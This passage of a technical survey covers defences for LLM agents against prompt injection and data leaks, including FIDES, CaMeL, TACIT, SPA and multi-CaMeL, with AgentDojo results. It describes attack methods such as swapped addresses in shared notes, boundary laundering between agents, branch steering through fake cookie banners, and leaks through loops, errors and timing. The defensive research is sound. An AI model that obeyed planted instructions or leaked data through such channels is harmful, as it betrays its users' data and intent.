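Text affects the context label only if it enters the context, so FIDES tries to keep restricted text out. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context's, the software stores the data in a variable and adds only the variable's name to the context. If a user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague on Slack, the model requests a Slack message with the variable's name as its body, and the software inserts the emails when it sends the message. The emails never enter the context, so they cannot influence the model's decision to send them. The stored text keeps its own label, so a policy can require a trusted recipient and still allow an untrusted body.

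An agent can forward an email without reading it, but summarising one requires a model to read it. FIDES handles this with the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A quarantined model with no tools reads the hidden text and writes a summary into another variable. The main model, which plans the steps and calls the tools, sees neither the text nor the summary. Instructions planted in the text can still corrupt the summary, for instance by making it empty, but the quarantined model cannot send anything.

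Some tasks require the planning model to have information from the hidden text. For example, to add a calendar entry whenever an email proposes a meeting, the planner needs information about whether an email does so. FIDES lets the planner query the quarantined model, but the answer must be yes or no or a choice from a fixed list. The software enforces this format as the model generates its answer. An attacker may be able to change the answer but cannot use it to pass instructions to the planner. FIDES records the type of answer in the label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no and block untrusted free text.

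This exception is riskier for private data, because a series of short answers can reveal a whole secret. Joining two yes-or-no labels produces another yes-or-no label, so the label does not record how many answers the planner has received.

The planner can also open a variable and read its text in full. The context then takes on the variable's label, and the usual restrictions apply to every later step.

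### Results on AgentDojo

With the checks off, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against the basic agent and 21 times against FIDES, but none succeeded against either agent with the checks on. The checks therefore provide the guarantee, and the variables recover some of the usefulness lost to the checks. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

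| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues' headline gain of 8 per cent is the difference between the last two averages. FIDES is still 34 points below the basic agent without checks. It did worse than the basic agent with checks only in travel, where many tasks use tools that may run on untrusted data and where GPT-4o had trouble using variables correctly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose to 68 per cent, and its average lead over the basic agent with checks grew to 16 points.

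In about 43 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks, the right steps depend on the content of the data, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in the other two settings. Some failures on these tasks are intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trusted action policy is meant to prevent. Hiding data can also lead to poorly founded decisions. In one task, the user asked the agent to change the password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The planner saw the amounts but not the descriptions, judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password.

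No attack succeeded, but that result depends on correct labels, which Costa and colleagues ensured by marking as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack uses. They also counted only attacks that broke the policy, so a Slack message that an attacker caused did not count if it contained no link and disclosed nothing private. In these tests FIDES created variables for untrusted data but not for private data, and it did not use restricted answers, so the results provide little evidence about how well variables or restricted answers protect secrets.

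Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that comparing completion rates understates the benefit of labels. Many products ask the user to approve each consequential action, so an agent without labels completes few tasks on its own. With the model o3-mini, the basic agent completed 24.3 per cent of AgentDojo tasks without needing any approval. Adding labels raised this to 35.5 per cent, because the user had to approve only calls that broke the policy. FIDES reached 50.1 per cent.

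The paper's own agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1 per cent. It gives the planner the labels and policies in advance, so the planner can choose steps the software will allow, and it requires the planner to justify opening a variable. These gains apply only if users would otherwise review every consequential action. For a user who has already chosen "Always Allow", labels improve security but don't save time.

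Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a benchmark in which web pages contain planted instructions. Attackers diverted the basic agent from its task in 15 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. WASP is an easy test for this design because its only user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, don't require the planner to read untrusted text.

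### Estimating which inputs mattered

Variables limit label creep by keeping text away from the model. Other researchers use software to estimate which parts of the context an answer needed, and keep only the labels of those parts. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) does this in four steps.

1. The model answers the question using all the documents.
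2. For each less restrictive label, the software removes the documents that exceed it and measures how much less likely the model is to produce the same answer.
3. If the loss is no greater than a chosen tolerance, λ, the software accepts that label.
4. The model writes a new answer from the remaining documents, and the new answer gets the less restrictive label.

If the software only changed the original answer's label, the protection would be no better than the estimate. The rewritten answer is safer because the model produces it without the removed documents. The method found the exact label in at least 75 per cent of cases on each of three datasets. In more than 85 per cent of cases involving agent conversations, its label was less restrictive than one based on the model's own account of its sources.

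*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the estimate before the model acts. A screener marks the passages relevant to the next step. The software joins their labels and blanks out every passage whose label the joined label does not cover. The model then works from what is left, and if the joined label is too strict for the tool the model requests, the software asks the user. The screener is either a second language model or a small neural network trained on attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input influenced the output.

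The software blanks out whatever the joined label does not cover, so a wrong estimate mainly makes the agent less useful. The model does not receive passages the screener misses, and the user gets an unnecessary question when the screener marks too much.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. It did not track one other attack, because the text containing it was labelled as the user's own. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10 per cent with the language model screening and by 7.4 per cent with the neural network.

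Zhong and colleagues also tested 37 tasks in which the agent had private data in its context. With the language model as screener, RTBAS asked for confirmation unnecessarily in 8.1 per cent of cases, compared with 29.7 per cent for a system that always asked. In 10.8 per cent of cases, it went ahead without the private data when it should have asked. On banking tasks, the screening roughly doubled the cost and increased the time from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds.

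Neither method fully removes the influence of the discarded text, because the estimate depends on that text. Suppose an agent has read a private file and drafts the comment "Done" for a public page. If the file made no difference, the software discards the file, labels the comment public and posts it. If the file did make a difference, the software blocks the comment. Someone expecting a comment on the page can learn from its absence that the file mattered. Denning's warning that a change of label can carry information applies here.

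*GIF* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no judgement with a measurement. It estimates how much small changes to a passage's internal representation would shift the probabilities of the model's possible outputs. If they would barely shift, the passage contributes little information. An operator can set a threshold above which the software intervenes. Because the estimate is based on small changes to the actual text, it is a weaker guide to what the model would have written if the secret had been quite different. A threshold also permits some leakage in each call.

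### Flows through the agent's decisions

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of steps, private data does not affect what outsiders can read. Private data can still influence which steps the agent takes, so an observer who sees the agent's tool calls may still learn something about it. The guarantee also does not cover leaks through timing or message sizes. Costa and colleagues chose this property because noninterference, which is stronger, would in practice forbid any publicly visible write after a tool had been able to read private data.

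Data can leak this way even when the planner receives only restricted answers, such as yes or no. If the policy treats those answers as harmless, the planner can receive a patient's test result as a yes or no and then reveal it through the health page it chooses.

Two designs label decisions as well as data. In *SPA* (2026), the software checks a plan before running it and keeps an extra label for the conditions that each step depends on. If a step runs only when a private test result is positive, the step inherits the result's label, and the software rejects the step if it would contact a public site. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for programs that call language models, also tracks such conditions. It guarantees a probabilistic form of noninterference, which suits models that choose words at random, but the guarantee does not cover leaks through programs that never finish.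 According to the paper, ignoring control flow weakens protection most where data and control are interchangeable. Agents are an example, because the text a model reads can determine its next action.

Replies to the user need checks too. FIDES as published treats them as inconsequential and checks only tool calls, so it would not have examined the image addresses that leaked data from Copilot. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could also apply policies to replies. *SPA* already checks every item before displaying it. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved hosts as public channels.

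### The Rule of Two

Maintaining sets of readers and labeling individual fields takes work. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, needs only three yes-or-no labels for a whole session: whether the agent processes untrusted input, whether it can access private data or sensitive systems, and whether it can change things or communicate externally. An agent may have any two of these properties. If a task requires all three in one session, the agent should have supervision, such as human approval.

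This is the coarsest label policy that still blocks Willison's lethal trifecta. A designer can apply it from the list of tools before the agent reads anything. But it cannot distinguish Priya from Marco, and it restricts an agent with access to private data even if the agent never uses that data. Microsoft's policy for GitHub checks for a similar combination in what the agent has actually read, so an agent that has not opened a private repository can still answer a public issue.

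The Rule of Two lets an agent have both private data and a way to send it out, as long as the agent receives no untrusted input. Coding agents can therefore follow the rule and still upload internal screenshots to public repositories, as some did in 2026. Microsoft's combination has the same gap, as does any policy that lets a trusted request release private data. A strict permitted flow policy would have blocked those uploads if the screenshots had carried labels and the software had identified the repositories as public.

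### Labels in products and in MCP

An agent may use tools from many suppliers, so the tools need a common way to exchange labels. Microsoft uses the field for additional information in MCP messages to label tool calls, results and individual parts of a result. Clients that do not support labels can still use a labelled server, but the labels do not protect them. A server can also publish a policy for each tool. In Microsoft's example for Teams, the policy looks up a channel's members and compares them with the permitted readers before the agent posts there. Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a standard for such labels and policies.

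Companies already have some of the information needed to label data. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that corporate mail servers mark messages from outside and that Google Workspace and SharePoint let organisations classify documents. But the agent's tools must preserve these labels. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent with one tool that may send private data in a message and another that returns sent messages labelled as public. The agent could remove the private label from data by sending it to its own user and reading the message back.

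GitHub's MCP server can label its results if the user turns the feature on. Its labels apply to whole repositories, so everything in a private repository counts as trusted. If an employee pastes a customer's bug report into one, the report and any instructions planted in it count as trusted too. For servers without labels, Microsoft has published a gateway that adds them, but someone has to write a labelling function for each tool and write or choose a policy for it.

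GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, maintains a context label if the user enables an experimental setting. So far, it checks only selected tools from GitHub's MCP server and does not support other MCP servers.

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. By default, the framework puts untrusted results in variables and processes them with a quarantined model. According to Microsoft, if a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its results as trusted and public. One omission can therefore open a leak without warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead, which would be safer but would interrupt more tasks. Once untrusted text enters the context, the resulting restriction lasts for the rest of the run unless the developer explicitly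 drops the text. The quarantined model can answer only single questions, so it cannot work through a document in several steps.

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a gateway between an agent and its MCP servers that relies on labels for tools instead of data. A developer or administrator marks the confidentiality of what each tool reads and where it writes as "high" or "low", and SAMOS tracks a level for the session. In the GitHub attack, the session becomes low when the agent reads the public issue, and SAMOS then refuses access to the private repository. This stops the attack one step earlier than Microsoft's policy, but it would also prevent an agent that had read a public bug report from looking for the bug in private code.

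One label per tool does not suit GitHub, where the same tool reads both public and private files. Ntousakis suggests either having the tool report the level of each file or splitting it into two tools. *Flowsh* has a similar limitation because it gives each network endpoint one label, whichever page the agent opens there. SAMOS also assumes that the tools are trustworthy, and Ntousakis tested it only on the GitHub attack. SAMOS requires people to label every tool by hand, and by July 2025 one directory listed more than 16,000 MCP servers.

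## Keeping the plan separate from the data

FIDES hides untrusted text in variables, but its planning model still chooses each step after seeing how the last one went. In CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", a model instead writes the whole plan before the agent reads any data. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

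### One request, step by step

CaMeL has three parts. A planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program line by line and records where each value came from and who may read it. The CaMeL paper calls these records capabilities, but they are tags on data, whereas Hardy's capabilities are permissions to use a resource.

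Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, discusses a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. The planning model might write this program:

```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
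address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose Alex makes the request. Alex, Bob and Dana attended the meeting and can all read and edit the notes, but only Alex and Bob may read the document. Dana has replaced Bob's address in the notes with her own.

1. The planning model writes the program from Alex's request. It has not seen the notes, so nothing in them can add a step.
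2. The interpreter fetches the notes and records their source and their readers, {Alex, Bob, Dana}.
3. The quarantined model extracts the document's name and the address, which is now Dana's. The interpreter gives both values the same source and readers as the notes.
4. The interpreter fetches the document. It records the notes as one of the document's sources, because the name came from them. The permitted readers are {Alex, Bob} ∩ {Alex, Bob, Dana} = {Alex, Bob}.
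5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the email tool's policy, which requires the recipient to be a permitted reader of the attachment. Dana is not, so the interpreter blocks the call or asks Alex.

The Dual LLM pattern alone would have sent Dana the document, because her edit changed a value and not the sequence of steps. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in Willison's design and added the policy check to fix it. If Dana had changed the document's name, Bob would have received the wrong document, but only if he was allowed to read it.

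The design also improves privacy because the company that runs the planning model sees the request but none of the notes or documents. Extracting a value is easier than writing a program, so a smaller quarantined model could do the extraction on the user's own computer.

### Results and cost

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a 67 per cent completion rate for CaMeL on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used for FIDES. Other researchers got lower figures in later reruns. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. That test used an adapted version of the released code, which may explain some of the difference.

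*The LLMbda Calculus* separates the effect of the policies from the effect of planning in advance. It reports results for the 16 banking tasks, each run three times. With policy checks off, CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs using GPT-5.2 and 34 using MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 18 using each model. As in the tests of FIDES, the policies forbid many of the banking tasks by design.

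In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack that the same researchers examined, the attacker needs a tool call that a program written for the user's request would never contain. Fixing the plan in advance usually defeats those attacks by itself. Stopping the other 47 depends on policies or the model's caution, because the attacker could also use the planned steps.

Fixing the plan in advance failed in two of the easier cases when the policy checks were off. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planning model wrote a program that read each instruction and called whichever tool it mentioned, so whoever wrote the file could control the agent again.

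CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured its token use on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and found that the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with an undefended agent. Each tool also needs its own policy, and Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools could end up with inconsistent policies that nobody audits.

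### Loops, errors and timing

CaMeL's interpreter checks the values that a program passes to tools. Which calls the program makes, how many it makes and when it makes them can also reveal a private value.

A program might loop through the overdue bills in a private file and open the same public web page once for each bill. The address never changes and contains nothing private, but the site's owner can learn the number of overdue bills by counting the visits.

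An error can reveal a private value by stopping the program. For example, a program might look up a field in a medical record and then open a public page. If the field is missing, the lookup may cause an error that stops the program before it opens the page. Someone who expected the page to be visited then learns that the field was missing. A program can also leak a private number through timing if it waits longer between two public requests when the number is larger.

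An attacker cannot use planted text to add these loops, because the planning model never reads that text. The attacker has to predict a program in which private data already controls a visible step. But a quarantined model may read planted text together with private data, and the text could make the model return a number that encodes the data. If the program repeats a visible step that many times, the attacker can recover the number by counting the repetitions in a server log.

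CaMeL has a stricter mode for such cases. *PolicySniff* (2026), a study of leaks through shared graphics processors, explains that this mode also tracks which values decide whether a step runs. Each visit to the public page then inherits the label of the private bills, so the policy can block the visit. It also covers the errors that Debenedetti and colleagues describe.

This tracking increases label creep. The software would block the page visits, or ask the user about them, even if the page was a harmless list of exchange rates. To cover errors, a tracker must also treat every step after a possible error as dependent on the data that could have caused the error. A program that starts by reading a private file may then need approval for each later public step.

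The interpreter gives programs no access to a clock, so they can't measure delays, but an outsider can still time requests as they arrive. Tallam and Miller suggest making sensitive operations always take as long as their slowest case. The interpreter also has no control over the hardware that runs the model. The channel in *PolicySniff* needs no tool call, because the observer times their own work on a graphics processor shared with the victim's model.

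*The LLMbda Calculus* identifies two more gaps in CaMeL. First, the interpreter raises a variable's label when a secret-dependent branch changes the variable, but not when the program skips that branch. Fenton's three-line program from the 1970s exploits this fault. Second, the loop that requests a new program from the planning model after a failure runs outside the interpreter, so nothing tracks what each failure reveals. One failed attempt may reveal only one bit, but repeated attempts can reveal a whole secret. CaMeL censors the error messages it returns to the planner, which reduces this leak but doesn't guarantee a limit on it.

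### Types that reject leaking code

A compiler can find some leaks before a program runs, and it also checks the branches that a particular run would skip. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a system in which the agent acts by writing code in the programming language Scala. The compiler rejects code that could send private data to an unauthorised destination.

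In TACIT, a capability is an object that permits an effect, such as writing to a file or using the network. Scala can record in a function's type which capabilities the function holds. A function with none is pure, meaning it can compute a result but cannot affect anything outside itself.

The software delivers private data in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's code can process the contents only through an operation called `map`, which accepts only pure functions:

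```
salaries.map(total)                  // accepted
salaries.map(s => website.send(s))   // rejected
```

The second function holds the capability `website`, so the compiler rejects it. The total from the first line stays inside a wrapper. The agent cannot choose a web page based on whether the total exceeds some threshold, because the result of that test would be wrapped too. Only code with a separate permission can open the wrapper.

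Odersky and colleagues give the example of an agent that compares confidential contracts. Its code finds the differences and passes them to a second language model, which has no tools and keeps no history, to summarize. The code then writes the summary to an approved file. The text of the contracts never enters the main model's context, so the system can protect the contracts even if that model is hostile.

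To rely on the guarantee, the user has to trust the Scala compiler, the TACIT library, the software that runs the code, and the second model. TACIT forbids language features that would let code hide the capabilities it uses. It cannot forbid errors such as division by zero, so it catches them at runtime and turns them into ordinary values, which the software can wrap. The time a pure function takes can still depend on the data, so timing can reveal something about the data.

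TACIT does not separate planning from untrusted text. The main model can read a web page, follow instructions planted in it and write new code, but the code must pass the compiler. Odersky and colleagues found no significant loss in task performance. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, TACIT resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. In the exception, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, which the benchmark's text matching counted as a successful attack.

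Even with types, strict policies prevent agents from completing some tasks. TypeGuard, a related system for the language Haskell, completed 15 of 21 AgentDojo Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

### Proofs checked by machine

The faults in CaMeL's interpreter show how easily a label tracker can miss a case. *The LLMbda Calculus* addresses this with a proof of noninterference that covers every program in its formal language, LLMbda, including programs that a model writes during a run. The proof is written in Lean, so a computer checks each step, and it applies to the same interpreter that calls the language model.

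The definition has to allow for a model that chooses words at random and for programs that never finish. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that an observer sees the result q under two different secrets. They may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the program does not finish. The two sets of probabilities are compatible if there is a set of numbers ω(q) such that

ω(q) ≥ μ(q) and ω(q) ≥ ν(q) for every q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1.

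Noninterference here means that changing the secret always gives compatible probabilities. Two sets of probabilities are compatible if the larger probabilities for each message add up to at most 1. Suppose an agent posts "Done" 90 per cent of the time under one secret and otherwise never finishes. Under another secret, it posts "Done" 80 per cent of the time, posts "Not yet" 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise never finishes. The larger probabilities are 0.9 for "Done" and 0.1 for "Not yet", which add up to 1, so the definition permits the difference. If the agent instead posted each message half the time under the second secret, the sum would be 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, and the agent would violate noninterference.

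If a program always finishes, compatible probabilities must be identical. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them is at most the average chance of not finishing, which is 10 per cent in the permitted example.

The interpreter closes the skipped-branch gap by stopping a program that would change public information inside a branch that depends on secret data. To avoid CaMeL's retry leak, the researchers' agent, Randori, first tests its program on artificial data and corrects mistakes there, then runs the final version on the user's real data.

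The proof leaves out several things that matter for a real agent:

- It compares results only when a program finishes, so it does not cover an outsider who watches requests while the program runs or measures the time between them.
- It assumes that every data source is part of the program, whereas real agents use outside services.
- It assumes that the language model's answers follow fixed probabilities that depend only on the conversation it receives.
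- It takes the labels as given, so a private file labelled public has no protection.

LLMbda also lets a program mark selected untrusted data as trusted, which is called endorsement. The researchers proved that endorsement cannot weaken the protection of secrets, but it can let an attacker's data influence an action. With endorsement, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs on GPT-5.2, and across three models two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. The researchers tested only the banking part of AgentDojo, with simulated tools.

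*PerMIT*, the design for labelled agent memory, also has proofs in Lean. These proofs cover a mathematical model. The designers argue by hand that the model matches the definitions in their paper, and they use a written proof for some cases, such as persistent memory entries from an aborted step. An error in either written argument could leave a gap that Lean would not detect.

### Sessions that span many requests

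CaMeL plans one request at a time, but users often refer back to earlier work. In *SPA*'s example, a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice from Acme and remember the details, then on Tuesday tells it to pay the invoice. The planner needs some information from Monday to identify the invoice, but if it reads the stored invoice, instructions planted in it can change the plan.

SPA stores the invoice in three parts: a description, the text itself and the text's label. The planner sees only the description, which includes the data's format, what the data represents and which request produced it. The planner wrote this description on Monday, before the agent fetched the invoice, so the invoice cannot have influenced it. The software retrieves the text and its label only when it runs the new plan.

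Each plan uses a small language with six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, asking a quarantined model, showing something to the user, choosing between branches, and repeating steps. Before running anything, the software checks every branch, including the labels of the conditions that control each step. The check uses labels, not the private values, so accepting or rejecting a plan does not reveal those values.

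SPA never sends a rejected plan back to the planner for correction. This removes the kind of retry loop that leaks data in CaMeL, but it also means that one mistake by the planner ends the request. A tool failure ends the request too, so an outsider waiting for a later public step might still learn something when that step never happens.

The researchers turned AgentDojo tasks into sequences of related requests to test delayed attacks:

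| Measure | Single requests | Sequences of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without flow checks | 53.0% | 62.5% |
| Tasks completed with flow checks | 29.0% | 35.3% |
| Successful attacks with flow checks | 0.0% | 0.2% |

With the checks on, SPA retrieved 89.9 per cent of the available stored results that later requests needed. Most of the lost tasks failed because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. For example, the account number on the Acme invoice comes from an outside document, so a strict policy blocks the payment even if the invoice is genuine.

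### Several agents, each with its own plan

A planted instruction can get past CaMeL by moving from one agent to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave separate CaMeL interpreters to a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent. A user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

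The coordinator and the database agent followed their original programs. But the coordinator included the summary in the sentence it sent to the messaging agent, which treated that sentence as its user's request. The messaging agent's planning model read the planted instruction in the sentence and added a step that emailed the data to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it reaches the next.

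The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into instructions, which the receiving agent's planner can read, and data, which the agent's program can use but its planner cannot see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The interpreter also passes on the record of each value's sources and permitted readers, so the next agent can apply the same policies.

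Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the AgentDojo tasks among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with separate CaMeL agents and none with multi-CaMeL. The strongest models gained little because, even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5 per cent. They warn that attacks adapted to a model succeed more often than these standard ones.

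On a second benchmark, which covers industrial maintenance tasks, separate CaMeL agents completed 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks than undefended agents, and multi-CaMeL completed another 3.2 points fewer. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average losses were smaller, at 13.4 and 0.85 points. None of the tests used policies on who may read data, so they do not measure how well multi-CaMeL keeps data private. Multi-CaMeL inherits the skipped-branch fault from CaMeL's interpreter, though it does not retry failed programs.

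### Policies inside a database

CaMeL tracks a database result after a tool returns it, but some policies depend on which rows the database used to compute that result. Summers, Mohammed and Wu argued in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2026) that the database should enforce such policies itself, an approach they call data flow control.

DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, illustrates the method with an agent that prepares tax returns. The agent reads a table of receipts and fills in a table of expenses, including the percentage of each expense that counts as a business cost. US law generally limits the deduction for meals to 50 per cent. Access control cannot enforce this limit, because the agent has to read every receipt. An ordinary check on the expenses table cannot enforce it either, because the receipt's category is in the receipts table.

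A data flow policy names the source table, the destination table and a condition that connects them. One policy removes any expense that comes from a meal receipt and claims more than 50 per cent. Another requires each expense to come from the receipt with the same number, and cancels the whole query otherwise. With both policies, the agent's entries would have these results:

| Receipt | Business use entered | Result |
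|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 100% | The database adds the expense |
| Meal | 50% | The database adds the expense |
| Meal | 100% | The database removes the expense |
| None | 100% | The database cancels the query |

A similar policy can protect privacy by requiring any public statistic to combine several users' receipts.

Recording the origin of every row can make a query 100 or even 1,000 times slower. The paper's method avoids this by rewriting the agent's query so that the database checks the condition while it computes the result. In one example, a query that took 100 milliseconds without the check took 100.11 milliseconds with it. The rewriting happens outside the database, so it works with many existing databases.

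DAPLab also asked two language models to check ten queries against the meal rule, which five of the queries broke. Neither model judged more than half of the queries correctly, and GPT-5.5 got half right by rejecting all of them. The sample is small, and the models could not directly see how the database had derived each row.

So far, the method covers only data that moves between tables within one query. If an agent copies receipts to a temporary table and later uses that table to fill in the expenses, the original policy no longer applies. The method also cannot follow a receipt that the agent reads into its context and then puts in an email. DAPLab is working on extending the method to tool calls and sequences of steps.

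### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Some tasks cannot have a complete plan in advance. An agent may have to follow a checklist in a file, find out why a payment failed or use a website it has never seen. The designs handle this in different ways:

| Design | When it fixes the steps | What happens if the data calls for another step |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL and multi-CaMeL | Before reading any data | The program uses a branch it already has, or the task fails |
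| SPA | At the start of each request | The request fails, and the user can make a new one |
| Randori | Before the real run | As in CaMeL, but the program can endorse chosen data in advance |
| TACIT | After each result | The agent writes more code for the compiler to check |
| Data flow control | One query at a time | The agent writes another query for the database to check |

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that early planning caused most of the failures in CaMeL and multi-CaMeL. Sometimes one agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The coordinator's program did not detect the change and continued, because its planner had not provided for that case.

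A planner can try to anticipate more cases. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner doesn't see the screen, so it writes branches for many possible situations, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of computer tasks.

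A plan with more branches also gives an attacker more choices to influence. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The agent's plan included a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. They call this branch steering because the attacker influences which planned step the agent takes without adding a new one.

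*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes an agent called COBRA. If only untrusted content can settle a condition in the plan, COBRA asks the user for clarification before it finalizes the plan. This helps when the user already knows the answer, but not when the user wanted the agent to find it.

Asking in advance would not have stopped the two successful attacks on Randori. The user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The same kind of task accounted for one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation, and its designers consider such attacks outside the threats CaMeL addresses. The agent did what the user asked in both cases. A label can show that the account number came from the file, but not whether the payment request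 is genuine, so a policy based on labels has to either block every such payment or let the forged one through.

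## Deciding when private data may be released

An agent that books a flight has to give the airline a name and a travel date. Both may come from private emails, so noninterference would forbid the booking and a strict label policy would block it. The agent's software needs a way to make exceptions, and a person or a program has to decide when one applies.

### What, who, where and when

Such an exception is called a declassification. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort the rules for allowing one by what the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

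A designer can answer the first question exactly by weakening noninterference. Let f(m) be the part of a secret m that the system may release, and let s(m) be everything an outsider sees when the public inputs stay fixed. The system releases no more than f if, for all secrets m and n,

f(m) = f(n) implies s(m) = s(n).

An outsider who already knows f(m) then learns nothing more. For the flight, f returns the traveller's name and travel date. If anything else in the mailbox changes, including the hospital appointment that explains the trip, the airline must still see the same thing.

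If f is encryption with a fixed key, two different secrets never give the same value of f, so this condition also accepts a program that publishes the secret unencrypted. Sabelfeld and Sands therefore advise designers to consider where a release happens as well as what it contains.

Limiting how much private data may be released is not enough if an attacker can choose which part is released. In one example, a shop is allowed to record four digits of a customer's card number at each purchase. An attacker who can choose the digits obtains all 16 after four purchases. Rules can also restrict when data may be released, based on an event or a length of time. For example, a vendor may release a software key only after payment.

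A complete rule for the flight might let the agent send the name and date (what) at the user's request (who), through the booking tool (where), once the user has picked a fare (when).

### Releases an attacker cannot steer

Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, concentrate on the attacker's influence. A declassification is robust if an attacker can neither cause it nor choose its content. In this program, `z` is secret and `y` is public:

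```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

Suppose a program uses `x` to decide whether to release the private data in `z`. The release is robust if an attacker can neither change `x` to control whether it happens nor copy another secret into `z` to control what it contains. The sensitivity of `z` does not affect whether the release is robust. Someone who interferes with a robust system learns no more than someone who only watches it, so a reviewer can judge its releases without considering every possible attack.

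In the GitHub leak, Sofia's issue both prompted the comment and determined which file it quoted. Integrity labels can enforce robustness by allowing a release only when nothing untrusted has influenced the decision or the content.

That rule would also stop an agent from telling a customer when a parcel will arrive, because the customer's untrusted email causes the release. Myers and colleagues allow for such cases with endorsement, which treats chosen untrusted data as trusted, and with qualified robustness, a weaker condition that gives untrusted data limited influence. They do not offer robustness as a complete test, and a release can meet it even when a user sends a salary list to the wrong person.

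### A policy for posting to a team channel

Microsoft has published a policy for an agent tool that posts messages to channels in Teams. The original is in Rego, a language for writing policies. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
readers := people who may read the message text
missing := channel members who are not in readers

allow  if the context is trusted
allow  if missing is empty
ask    if missing can be computed
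deny   otherwise
```

The readers in the first line come from the message's confidentiality label. For the second line, the policy engine looks up the channel's current members in Teams and removes from that list everyone who may already read the text. It then tries the four rules in order and applies the first that fits.

The first "allow" is the robust declassification rule. If nothing untrusted has entered the agent's context, the agent may post to anyone, because planted instructions cannot have caused the post. The second "allow" lets an agent with untrusted content in its context post if every member is already allowed to read the message. Otherwise the user gets a question that identifies the people who would gain access. Under Microsoft's policy, the user is asked if the number of members without access is zero or more, which is true of any count. The policy therefore blocks the post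 only if it cannot compute the number, for instance because the membership lookup failed.

Suppose only Alex and Priya may read a message about a product launch, and an agent is about to post it in a channel that also includes Marco. If the agent has read an outside web page, the system first asks Alex whether Marco may see the message. If the agent has read only trusted material, the policy lets it post without asking. That is right if Alex asked for a post in that channel, but the policy also allows the post if the model picked the wrong channel.

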